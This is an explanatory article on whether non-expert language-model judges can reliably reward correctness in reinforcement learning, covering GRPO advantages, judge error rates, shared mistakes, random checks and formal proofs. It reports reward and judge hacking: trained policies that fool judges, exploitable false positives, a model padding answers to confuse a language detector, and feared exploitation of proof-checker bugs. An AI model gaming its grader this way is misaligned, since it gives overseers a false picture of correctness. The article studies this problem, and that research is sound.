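# Can a non-expert grader reliably reward correctness it cannot check?

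## How a grader's verdict becomes a training reward

Developers improve large language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In arithmetic or programming, a short program can grade attempts by comparing the final answer with a key or by running tests. Much other work has no key, so a person or a second language model has to read the attempt and judge it. This grader is often a non-expert, meaning it could not reliably solve the problem unaided. Training on its verdicts may make the model right more often, or it may only get more of the model's answers accepted.

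Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, reports a small language model's solution to a school word problem partway through training. The model had to find how many pictures Randy, Peter and Quincy drew altogether, given that Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. It correctly calculated 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The grader, a larger language model, saw the problem and the solution but had no answer key. It scored the solution 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, which counted as acceptance.

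A language model used as a grader is usually called a judge. This one was asked only to say Yes or No to whether the final answer was correct, and it wrote out no working. A model of its size could very probably have added the three numbers if the prompt had asked it to, so strictly speaking this is a grader that did not check rather than one that could not. The difference doesn't affect the model in training, because the reward is the same either way.

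### From verdict to update

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action. A language model's actions are tokens, the words and word fragments it produces one after another. The model picks each token at random according to those probabilities, so ten attempts at one problem give ten somewhat different solutions. Some will be right and some wrong, and training uses those differences.

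A widely used procedure is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of answers to the same problem (64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*, 8 in Wang's experiment) and the grader gives each a reward r. Each answer then gets an advantage A, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the average of its own group:

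A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update raises the probability of every token in an answer if the answer's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. In the basic version all tokens of an answer share one advantage, so the correct step 5 + 3 = 8 and the wrong final sum become more or less likely together. A clipping rule limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. Many versions, though not Wang's, also penalise the policy for drifting from its starting point.

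Suppose four attempts at the pictures problem end in 41, 41, 31 and 33. The correct answer is 41. The third attempt made an addition error, and the fourth forgot Peter. An answer key gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If a judge replaces the key and accepts the 31 but rejects the 33, the rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The advantages are then +0.58 for each of the first three attempts and −1.73 for the last. The attempt with the addition error, which had an advantage of −1 under the key, now has the same advantage as the two correct attempts.

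A wrong verdict does more harm on a problem that the policy cannot solve at all. If all four answers are wrong, the answer key gives each a reward of zero, so every advantage is zero. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that a group whose rewards are all equal gives no gradient. But if a judge accepts one of the four wrong answers, that answer gets an advantage of +1.73, the largest possible in a group of four. The procedure also makes no allowance for a doubtful verdict. *DeepSeekMath* observes that methods of this family rely entirely on the reward, and adds that even a carefully annotated collection of mathematical solutions had about 20% of its labels wrong.

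Wang's judge gave fractional scores instead of the example's ones and zeros, and training used each score directly as the reward. An answer gains probability when its score is above its group's average and loses it when the score is below, so an answer scored 0.82 gains probability in a group that averages 0.6 and loses it in one that averages 0.9.

### With a key, with the key in view, and without one

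A verifiable reward is one that a program computes from an answer key, a test suite or a formal proof check. Researchers measure every other grader against it, though it is not perfect. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of grading errors, cite an audit of four set-ups of common mathematics checkers. The set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference but written differently.

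Such rules can also check fewer problems than one might expect. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of mathematics problems from real examinations had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. Across many subjects, the share was 45.4%. They instead used a judge that decides whether a response agrees with an expert's reference answer. Two quite different language models gave nearly the same verdicts when used as the judge (their agreement, corrected for chance, was above 0.86, where 1 is perfect).

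A reference-free judge has the problem and the response but no correct answer, test suite or proof check. According to *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a supplied answer turns judging into comparison, whereas without one the judge must provide the standard itself. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) tested both kinds of grading on the same 4,530 answers to questions about solar-cell research. According to a database, 20.4% of the answers were correct. Claude Opus 5.5, a leading commercial model, accepted 0.1% of the wrong answers when it had the correct answer and 11.1% when it did not. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller open model, accepted 10.3% and 45.7%. Giving Claude passages from the literature instead of the correct answer reduced its rate only to 8.9%, which is unsurprising because many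 of the questions required statistics over more papers than the passages could cover. These questions are hard for any reader without the data, so the gap may be narrower on other questions.

Developers use reference-free judges mostly because the work they would like to train for has no answer key. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) note that many theorems have no final number to compare, that faulty reasoning can produce a correct number, and that an open problem has no known solution to consult. They point out that people can still find faults in a proof without a reference solution, and they set out to train a model to do the same. Checking a research plan properly would require carrying it out, which *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) calls infeasible for open-ended scientific questions. *Judging the Judges*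 (2026) says that automatic checks do not exist for medical questions and the like. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which compares judges on long texts, had to leave out reference-based grading for one of its datasets because suitable reference answers were not available. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), says that programs cannot verify the vast majority of real-world tasks.

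Several of these projects give the judge a rubric, a list of points that a good response should meet. In the work on research plans, the judge had the rubric but the policy did not, which was meant to make a plan easier to grade than to write. Such a rubric contains some of the information in an answer key, so a judge with a good one is better equipped to grade than a judge without one.

Reference-free judging is hard to evaluate on the tasks that need it, because nobody can say which verdicts were mistaken. Researchers therefore mostly test it on problems with known answers and keep the answers from the judge. Chen and colleagues say that open-ended writing motivates their work but that their method cannot yet handle it, since it requires a single correct answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) uses a hidden check on every problem, an exact comparison with the true answer,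 only to audit the judge and the reward. The check never enters the judge's prompt or the reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a stronger model to decide what is correct, but some of its policies learned to deceive that model as well. Known answers are safer, but relying on them means that much of the evidence comes from problems with a single numerical answer, and applying it to proofs or medical advice is an inference. That inference could be wrong in either direction, since, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, a simple local check, such as one of units, sometimes makes an answer much easier to verify than to find.

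### Measuring a grader on 100 answers

The usual measures can be calculated for the judge that accepted 31 pictures. The table applies Wang's error rates from before training to 100 answers and assumes half are correct, roughly the policy's success rate in the first training steps.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 11 | 39 | 50 |
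| All answers | 51 | 49 | 100 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, here 40 of 50, or 0.80. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 11 of 50, or 0.22. TPR minus FPR gives J, the strength of the correctness signal in a yes/no verdict, which is 0.58 here. A correct answer receives an average reward of 0.80 and a wrong one 0.22. GRPO subtracts the group mean from both, which leaves the difference between them, J, as the training signal for correctness. A grader with a J of zero accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts provide no such signal.

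The acceptance rate, 51%, is a poor guide by comparison. It exceeds the true accuracy by only one percentage point, a difference Zhou calls the judge–truth gap, because false acceptances and false rejections nearly cancel, even though 21 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. Han and colleagues observed the same effect when they gave Claude Opus 5.5 literature passages to grade with. It estimated overall accuracy at 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%, while rejecting a third of the correct answers.

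TPR and FPR both depend on the score threshold for accepting an answer. Wang chose a threshold that gave a TPR of 0.80, and a stricter one would have lowered both rates. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the grader scores a randomly picked correct answer above a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang's judge had an AUC of 0.873 before training. The AUC of yes/no verdicts alone is (1 + J)/2, which would be 0.79 here. It is lower because the verdicts leave out some of the information in the scores.

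Chen and colleagues warn that a judge can get an AUC above 0.5 on answers pooled from different questions while ignoring the answers themselves. Easy questions get more correct answers than hard ones, so the judge only has to score each question by how easy it looks. That judge would be useless in GRPO, because it would give all answers to one problem the same reward and every advantage would be zero. The relevant AUC for GRPO compares correct and wrong answers to the same question.

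Calibration is a different property, which a grader has if its scores match how often the answers are correct. For example, 80% of the answers it scores 0.8 are correct. Wang used answers sampled before training to calibrate each judge's raw scores. If that calibration holds, 18 of every 100 answers scored 0.82 are wrong, and the answer of 31 pictures might be one of them. Calibration alone does not make a reward useful. A grader that gave 0.5 to every answer in the table would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUC would be 0.5 and its reward would not favor correct answers over wrong ones.

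### What "reliably" has to mean

All of these figures depend on both the grader and the set of answers it grades. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that, in competition mathematics, one reference-free Qwen judge had an AUC of 0.876 on answers by OpenAI's gpt-oss and 0.744 on answers by Qwen models. Training changes the answers by moving the policy towards whatever the grader scored highly, so after a hundred updates the table above no longer describes the policy. Wang's judge stayed fixed throughout training, yet its FPR on this policy's answers rose from 0.22 to 0.54 (nearer 0.50 after allowing for correct answers that the scoring program had misread).

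A grader rewards correctness reliably if its rewards still track correctness after the policy has been trained on them. Higher-scored answers from the trained policy must still be more likely to be correct, and a rise in the acceptance rate must come with a matching rise in accuracy. This is stricter than requiring a good score on a fixed test. Liu and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, judges that reason before scoring and judges that do not performed much more similarly on a fixed test, but had very different effects when used to train policies. Gupta and Joshi suspect that fixed tests generally understate the problem, since almost every published error rate comes from answers that no policy had optimised against the grader being tested.

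The effect of a given FPR on training depends on what causes the errors. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when it follows from a property of the answer that the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce. The grader could have accepted the 11 wrong answers in the table through unrelated slips, or because they share a property, such as a confident final line after a sum that was never worked out. The FPR is 0.22 in both cases, but the policy can learn to repeat the errors only if they share such a property.

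## What a grader can know about an answer it cannot check, in theory

A judge without an answer key can solve the problem itself and see whether its answer agrees with the one it is grading. Chen and colleagues assume that the judge has no other evidence, so its ability to grade depends on its ability to solve. They acknowledge that this assumption is too strong for some tasks, but it makes it possible to calculate how informative a verdict can be.

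### A judge that grades by solving

In their model, the judge solves the problem without any influence from the candidate, then accepts the candidate if their answers match and rejects it if they differ. The judge's competence c is the probability that its own answer is correct. When the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to have chosen any of the k − 1 wrong answers, where k is the number of possible answers, such as 4 in a multiple-choice test.

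When the candidate is correct, the judge accepts it exactly when its own answer is correct too:

TPR = c

When the candidate is wrong, the judge can accept it only by being wrong as well, which has probability 1 − c, and by hitting on the same one of the k − 1 wrong answers:

FPR = (1 − c) / (k − 1)

The AUC follows from these two rates. The judge ranks a correct answer above a wrong one if it accepts the correct one and rejects the wrong one, which has probability TPR × (1 − FPR). If it accepts both or rejects both, they tie, and a tie counts half. Adding up these cases gives

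AUC = ½ (1 + TPR − FPR)

A judge with a competence of 0.4 on questions with four options has a TPR of 0.4, an FPR of 0.6 / 3 = 0.2, and an AUC of 0.6. Its own solutions are wrong more often than right, but it still accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones because its mistakes are split among three options.

The AUC is above 0.5 whenever the TPR is above the FPR. Substituting the two formulas gives c(k − 1) > 1 − c, which simplifies to c > 1/k. That threshold is the success rate of blind guessing, or 25% with four options. A judge below it would do harm, because it would accept wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones. With four options and a competence of 0.1, it would accept 30% of the wrong answers and only 10% of the correct ones.

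For free-text answers, the number of possible wrong answers is practically unlimited, so the FPR approaches zero and the AUC approaches (1 + c)/2. The same judge with a competence of 0.4 would have an AUC of 0.7. This limit is too high for school mathematics, where wrong answers follow patterns. In the problem about Randy, Peter and Quincy's pictures, leaving out Peter's pictures gives 33, and a judge that made the same mistake would accept the policy's 33.

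### Shared mistakes

Chen and colleagues therefore give another version, which does not assume that mistakes scatter. It replaces the FPR formula with a single number ρ, the probability that the judge's own answer matches a wrong candidate, so that AUC = ½ (1 + c − ρ). Suppose the judge with a competence of 0.4 gives the same wrong answer as the policy in 40% of the cases where the policy is wrong. It then accepts 40% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so its AUC is 0.5. Its verdicts contain no information about correctness, even though its competence is well above the 25% threshold.

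If judge and policy share mistakes at least as often as chance would produce, exceeding the 1/k threshold is necessary but not sufficient for the judge to have an AUC above 0.5. Random noise in the judge's scores is less harmful, since it moves the AUC towards 0.5 but never past it.

Language models share mistakes much more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had chosen at random. In a larger collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% at random. If a judge with a competence of 0.4 shares 60% of its mistakes in this way, ρ is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the AUC is 0.52.

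The table shows how much depends on shared mistakes when competence stays at 0.4.

| How the judge's mistakes relate to the policy's | TPR | FPR | J | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, mistakes never coincide | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Four options, mistakes scatter evenly | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Four options, 60% of joint mistakes coincide | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Four options, judge matches 40% of wrong answers | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
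| All joint mistakes coincide | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

Kim and colleagues also tested a judge very similar to Chen and colleagues', using one accurate model's answers as the key to grade the other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because it could not reward a correct answer to a question it had got wrong. The mistakes of more accurate pairs of models coincided more, but a more accurate judge also has fewer mistakes to share. If the judge's competence is 0.9, J is at least 0.8 even if all its mistakes coincide with the policy's.

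Using a judge from another company helps less than one might hope. In Kim and colleagues' regression, sharing a developer raised two models' agreement on mistakes by only 2 percentage points in the four-option collection and 7 in the other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise reports that judges' errors were about as correlated across providers as within the same provider. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), however, found that models often favor solutions resembling their own reasoning and that checking by a different model family was often more useful than self-checking. These findings could well both hold, because a judge from another family lacks the policy's preference for its own style of reasoning but may still have the misconceptions common to most models.

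Adding judges runs into the same difficulty. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote reached only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The models that failed a question had chosen the same wrong option 87% of the time. Zhou analyzes the problem in theory, for panels of judges that all respond to how plausible an answer looks. Two judges who each accept half of all wrong answers would both accept only a quarter if they erred independently, but if each accepts the more plausible half, the second judge adds nothing. Zhou proves that no voting rule solves this, provided that an extra vote for an answer never counts against it, so a wrong answer that every judge finds plausible still gets through.

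### Telling easy problems from correct answers

The formulas so far describe a single problem. Over a whole test, a judge that can only tell which problems are easy can still score above chance. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are correct, but only one answer to the second is. A judge that gives every answer to the first question a 1 and every answer to the second a 0 has an AUC of 0.9 over all twenty answers, although it ignores what the answers contain.

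Ten correct and ten wrong answers form 100 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. In 82 pairs the two answers belong to different questions, and the score ranks the correct one higher in 81 of them. In the other 18 pairs both answers belong to the same question and tie. Each tie counts as half, so the total is 81 + 9 = 90 out of 100.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, turns this split into a general formula:

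pooled AUC = λ × (AUC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUC between problems)

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both answers belong to the same problem, which is 0.18 in the example. A score that depends only on the problem has a within-problem AUC of exactly 0.5. If a test has one answer per problem, λ is zero, and the pooled AUC, however high, involves no comparisons between answers to the same problem.

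The effect is large in real data. Bulut predicted which of 192,000 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 were correct, using a measure of problem difficulty that did not use the solutions, and got an AUC of 0.873. Bulut also reconstructed a published method that predicts success from a model's internal signals after its first four tokens. Its AUC was 0.849 when pooled across problems but 0.496 within problems. Neither predictor was a judge, but the formula applies to judges' scores in the same way. On one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, the difficulty effect accounted for 0.12 of the judge's AUC.

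Comparing answers to the same problem avoids this, because any part of the judge's score that depends only on the problem cancels out. Chen and colleagues prove that adding such a part leaves this within-question AUC unchanged, and that the 1/k threshold still applies to it. Competence here becomes an average that gives more weight to problems with many pairs of correct and wrong answers. The comparison needs several answers per problem, with at least one correct and one wrong.

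Comparing within problems doesn't remove shared mistakes. If the judge always forgets Peter in the pictures problem, it will reject the correct answer, 41, and accept 33. Its AUC within that problem will be below 0.5, however well it does on others.

### Committing to an answer first

Chen and colleagues' model takes it for granted that the judge's solution is independent of the candidate. Zhou asks what a judge guarantees if it really does work that way, for example by writing down its own answer before it uses the candidate, and accepts only an exact match. To accept a wrong candidate, this judge must itself have produced the same wrong answer, so it must have failed to solve the problem. It follows that

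FPR ≤ 1 − solving accuracy

The bound makes no assumption about how mistakes are distributed. It corresponds to the last row of the table, where every mistake the judge makes matches the policy's and a competence of 0.4 allows an FPR of 0.6. It also implies that solving a given problem more than half the time is sufficient for J to be positive on that problem, whatever mistakes the judge shares with the policy. Such a judge accepts correct answers with a probability above 0.5 and any wrong answer with a probability below 0.5.

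Zhou uses the bound to test whether candidate answers influence the judge. One judge, a small Qwen model, solved 93% of a set of school mathematics problems on its own. If its verdicts depended only on its own solutions, it should have accepted at most about 7% of wrong answers. When Zhou gave it answers from a policy trained to score well with it, and told it to solve each problem before scoring, it accepted 71.9% of the wrong ones. Its own mistakes can explain only a small part of that, so the candidate answers must have influenced the rest.

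Strictly, the solving accuracy should be measured on the problems the policy got wrong, which may be harder. This makes little difference here because the policy failed on about 70% of the audited problems. Even if all of the judge's own failures were among them, the ceiling would rise only to about 10%.

Zhou uses the excess of 0.649 over the ceiling to calculate the minimum information that must have passed from the candidate to the judge's supposedly independent answer. The minimum is 2 × 0.649² = 0.84 nats, or 1.2 bits, slightly more than the answer to one yes/no question. This calculation assumes that the judge followed its instructions and solved the problem before comparing answers. The judge may instead have reacted to the candidate without solving anything, which would produce the same excess. Also, a low FPR does not prove that a judge is independent.

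The bound offers little protection when the judge is a weak solver. A judge that solves 20% of the problems may accept up to 80% of the wrong answers, and in Zhou's programming experiment, committing to an answer first made the weakest judge worse. Exact matching also works only for answers short and definite enough to compare, which rules out essays and most proofs.

Chen and colleagues expect that seeing the candidate answer can help, however, on recall questions, where a judge may recognize an answer it could not have produced. They therefore treat solving accuracy as a lower estimate of grading competence, and offer this as one possible reason a judge in their tests did better than the formula allowed.

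### Checking without solving

For some problems, a grader can be almost certain that an answer is correct without being able to find it. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a simple way to check the multiplication of large tables of numbers, called matrices. Someone proposes a matrix C as the product of two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns. The grader proceeds as follows.

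1. Make a column r of n entries, tossing a coin to choose 0 or 1 for each.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. This gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two results differ. If they agree, start again with new coin tosses, and accept C after 20 agreements.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the policy proposes a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If r is (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the grader misses the mistake. If r is (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the grader rejects the answer.

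A correct product always passes, while a wrong one passes a single trial with probability at most one half. If C is wrong, it differs from the true product in at least one entry, and one coin toss multiplies that entry. Once all the other tosses are fixed, the two possible results of this toss give different values for the gap between A(Br) and Cr in that row, so at most one of them can make the gap zero. A wrong product therefore passes 20 independent trials with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

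Each trial takes about 3n² multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes n³. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 trials take 60 million multiplications and the ordinary method takes a billion. Faster methods exist, and many researchers expected that the number of multiplications could be brought down almost to n², which would have left checking with very little advantage on huge matrices. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI released a proof in November 2026 that this is impossible, because the number of multiplications in the best possible method grows as n to the power 2.25.

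Under Chen and colleagues' model, a judge that could never multiply two large matrices correctly would have zero competence, and its verdicts would be useless. With Freivalds' check, the same judge has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of at most one in a million. The guarantee covers every wrong matrix, including one that a policy has learned to produce, as long as the grader tosses its coins after the policy has answered. If the grader used the same 20 columns every time, training could find wrong matrices that pass the check on those columns.

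Formal proofs are the other standard case. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, which in practice takes a computer. In Lean, the system most popular among mathematicians, a proof counts only if a small program called the kernel accepts it. The kernel tests whether each step follows by a permitted rule, and it can do this without information about how anyone found the step or where the argument is heading.

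An answer can be far easier to check than to find. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859 when Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof in November 2026. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and an independently written checker accepted it in just under 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

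Proof checkers are programs and can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models helped find a number of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, which raised the worry that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen a model do this without being told to. Lean's developers and users run several independent checkers on the same proof, and some of these checkers have now been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

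In both cases the answer comes with enough material to test it against the problem, and any wrong answer will fail a fixed procedure, either certainly or with a known probability. The grader has to carry out the procedure correctly but doesn't need an opinion about the answer. A policy gains nothing by making its answer more plausible, because the result of the procedure doesn't depend on plausibility.

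### What a formal check certifies

A proof checker guarantees that a proof establishes the statement written in the formal language, but someone still has to decide whether that statement means what it should. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error makes the statement impossible to prove. An error that made a statement too easy would be more dangerous in training, because the policy could earn a full reward for proving something trivial.

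Published work has such gaps. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results. Xena reports that for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. One paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. The matrix multiplication result has a smaller mismatch. Maier notes that the formal version leaves out division, which the written theorem allows, though this makes only a slight difference for the exponent.

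Some statements take much more work to read than others. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted its wording. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. For a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. A non-expert can run the proof checker on such a result but has no good way to judge the definitions.

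### Solutions in ordinary language

Matrix products and formal proofs are a minority of the reasoning that models produce, and people disagree about how far the advantage of checking extends to the rest. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that the common claim that models verify better than they generate can refer to several different things: recognizing a fact that one could not recall, computational problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find, or preferring the better of two pieces of writing without being able to write it. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

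For step-by-step reasoning, *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that a solver has to discover a whole chain of deductions, whereas a checker only has to test whether the proposed chain holds together. That test would catch the solution with 31 pictures, since 5 + 8 + 28 is not 31. But a solution that forgets Peter and writes 5 + 28 = 33 contains no false step. To reject it, the grader has to return to the question and work out what the solution left out. In a formal proof, the checker would find that the last line is not the required statement, but ordinary prose has no such mechanism.

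*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some evidence that checking is still easier than solving. Three models wrote solutions to very hard mathematics problems and then graded their own steps, with human annotators deciding which steps were correct. The models consistently graded a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But a model that approved every step would grade correctly exactly the share it had written correctly, so the result shows only that the models did better than blanket approval, not that they could reliably find the errors.

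*Variation in Verification* (2025) compares solving and verifying more directly and finds that the relation depends on the difficulty of the problem. On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving were consistently better at verifying. On easy problems, strong models with similar solving ability differed widely as verifiers, so even near-perfect solving does not ensure good verdicts. On hard problems, greater solving ability improved verification little. A judge's solving ability is therefore most informative about its grading on problems of medium difficulty.

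## What training does with wrong verdicts, in theory and with planted errors

Most graders have nothing like a proof checker, so some of their verdicts will be wrong, and the policy trains on those too. Researchers have worked out the effect mathematically for simple kinds of error. They have also tested it by deliberately changing some of the verdicts from a checker that has the answer key, which lets them compare the reward with the truth at every step.

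### The signal that random errors leave

An error is random if its chance depends only on whether the answer is correct, and on nothing else in the question or the answer. A grader with random errors has a fixed FPR and a fixed false negative rate (FNR), the share of correct answers that it rejects. Since TPR is 1 − FNR, the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers can be written as

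J = 1 − FPR − FNR

With an answer key the difference would be 1, so random errors multiply it by J.

Gupta and Joshi cite measurements by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones, which gives a J of 0.90. A language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones, which gives a J of 0.50. If the errors were random, the language-model verifier would provide a little over half as much signal as the rule-based checker.

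GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers is therefore J/σ. In the simplest version of their model, the probability p of answering a given problem wrongly changes during training as

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

where η is the size of the training steps. Every factor on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, p falls towards zero, and a lower J only makes this slower. At a J of 0.5, training would need roughly twice as many steps. If J is zero there is no systematic change, and if it is negative the policy gets worse until it is always wrong. The formula also implies that a policy which never solves a problem will not start to, since p = 1 makes the right-hand side zero. When training penalises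 drift from the starting model, the policy settles somewhere in between, at a level that depends on J.

### Why the same grader is worse for a weak policy

J describes only the grader. The number of wrong answers it accepts also depends on the policy. The table shows this for a grader with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 judging 100 answers.

| Policy's accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong | Acceptance rate minus accuracy |
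|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18 | 24 | 57% | +22 points |
| 50% | 45 | 15 | 25% | +10 points |
| 80% | 72 | 6 | 8% | −2 points |

J is 0.6 in every row, but at 20% accuracy most of the answers that training reinforces are wrong, because the policy produces four wrong answers for each correct one. Correct answers still gain on average, but only because the grader accepts a larger share of them than of wrong ones. The grader's rejections are much more trustworthy, since only 2 of the 58 are mistaken. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses this difference by treating rejected answers as reliable counterexamples and accepted ones as unlabelled. With this grader, the advantage would disappear as the policy improved, because at 80% accuracy 8 of the 22 rejections are mistaken.

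The last column is the judge–truth gap. The acceptance rate is accuracy·(1 − FNR) + (1 − accuracy)·FPR, and subtracting the accuracy gives Zhou's formula:

gap = (1 − accuracy)·FPR − accuracy·FNR

The gap is largest when the grader accepts everything (FPR 1, FNR 0), and it then equals 1 − accuracy. A policy that is right 20% of the time can therefore look at most 80 points better than it is, and one that is right 90% of the time at most 10.

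If the grader's error rates stay fixed, the gap shrinks as the policy improves. If the gap widens while accuracy holds steady or rises, the grader must be accepting a larger share of wrong answers or rejecting a smaller share of correct ones.

### Random errors in training

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. A program ran tests on each attempt, then flipped the result with set probabilities. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. The table shows the share it solved after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

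| J | FPR | FNR | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory, including the near-total failure with a grader only slightly worse than a coin toss. The claim that noise only slows training is less secure, because the runs ended before the noisy ones could have caught up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) tested that claim with two smaller Qwen models learning school mathematics, giving noisy runs more attempts per problem. The accuracy gap persisted, and each increase in computing brought much less improvement than the one before.

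In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO, the older method from which GRPO derives. They planted errors by flipping the rewards for whole questions, so that every correct attempt at a flipped question earned 0 and every wrong attempt earned 1. With 40% of questions flipped, J is only 0.2, yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with no flips. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

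Such a large gain from such a weak signal suggests that the model already had most of the ability. Lv and colleagues make this argument, and found that Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker reasoner, tolerated much less noise. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when the verdicts on 30% of questions were flipped, although J was still 0.4. One model's tolerance of noise is therefore poor evidence of how much another will tolerate.

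### Errors that the policy can learn to cause

Random errors do limited harm because they do not consistently favor any one kind of wrong answer. In the pictures problem, a random false positive may go to 31 in one round and to 33 in the next, but over many rounds both answers earn less reward than 41 does. Exploitable false positives can do more harm because the policy can collect the reward repeatedly by producing the feature that the grader accepts.

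In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error by training two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an accurate checker, the models went from about 20% correct to about 90% in 500 steps. The researchers then repeated the training with one planted error at a time.

Random errors mostly delayed learning, and so did systematic false negatives, even extreme ones. For example, one checker rejected every answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then kept improving. OLMo3-7B kept answering in English but inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector.

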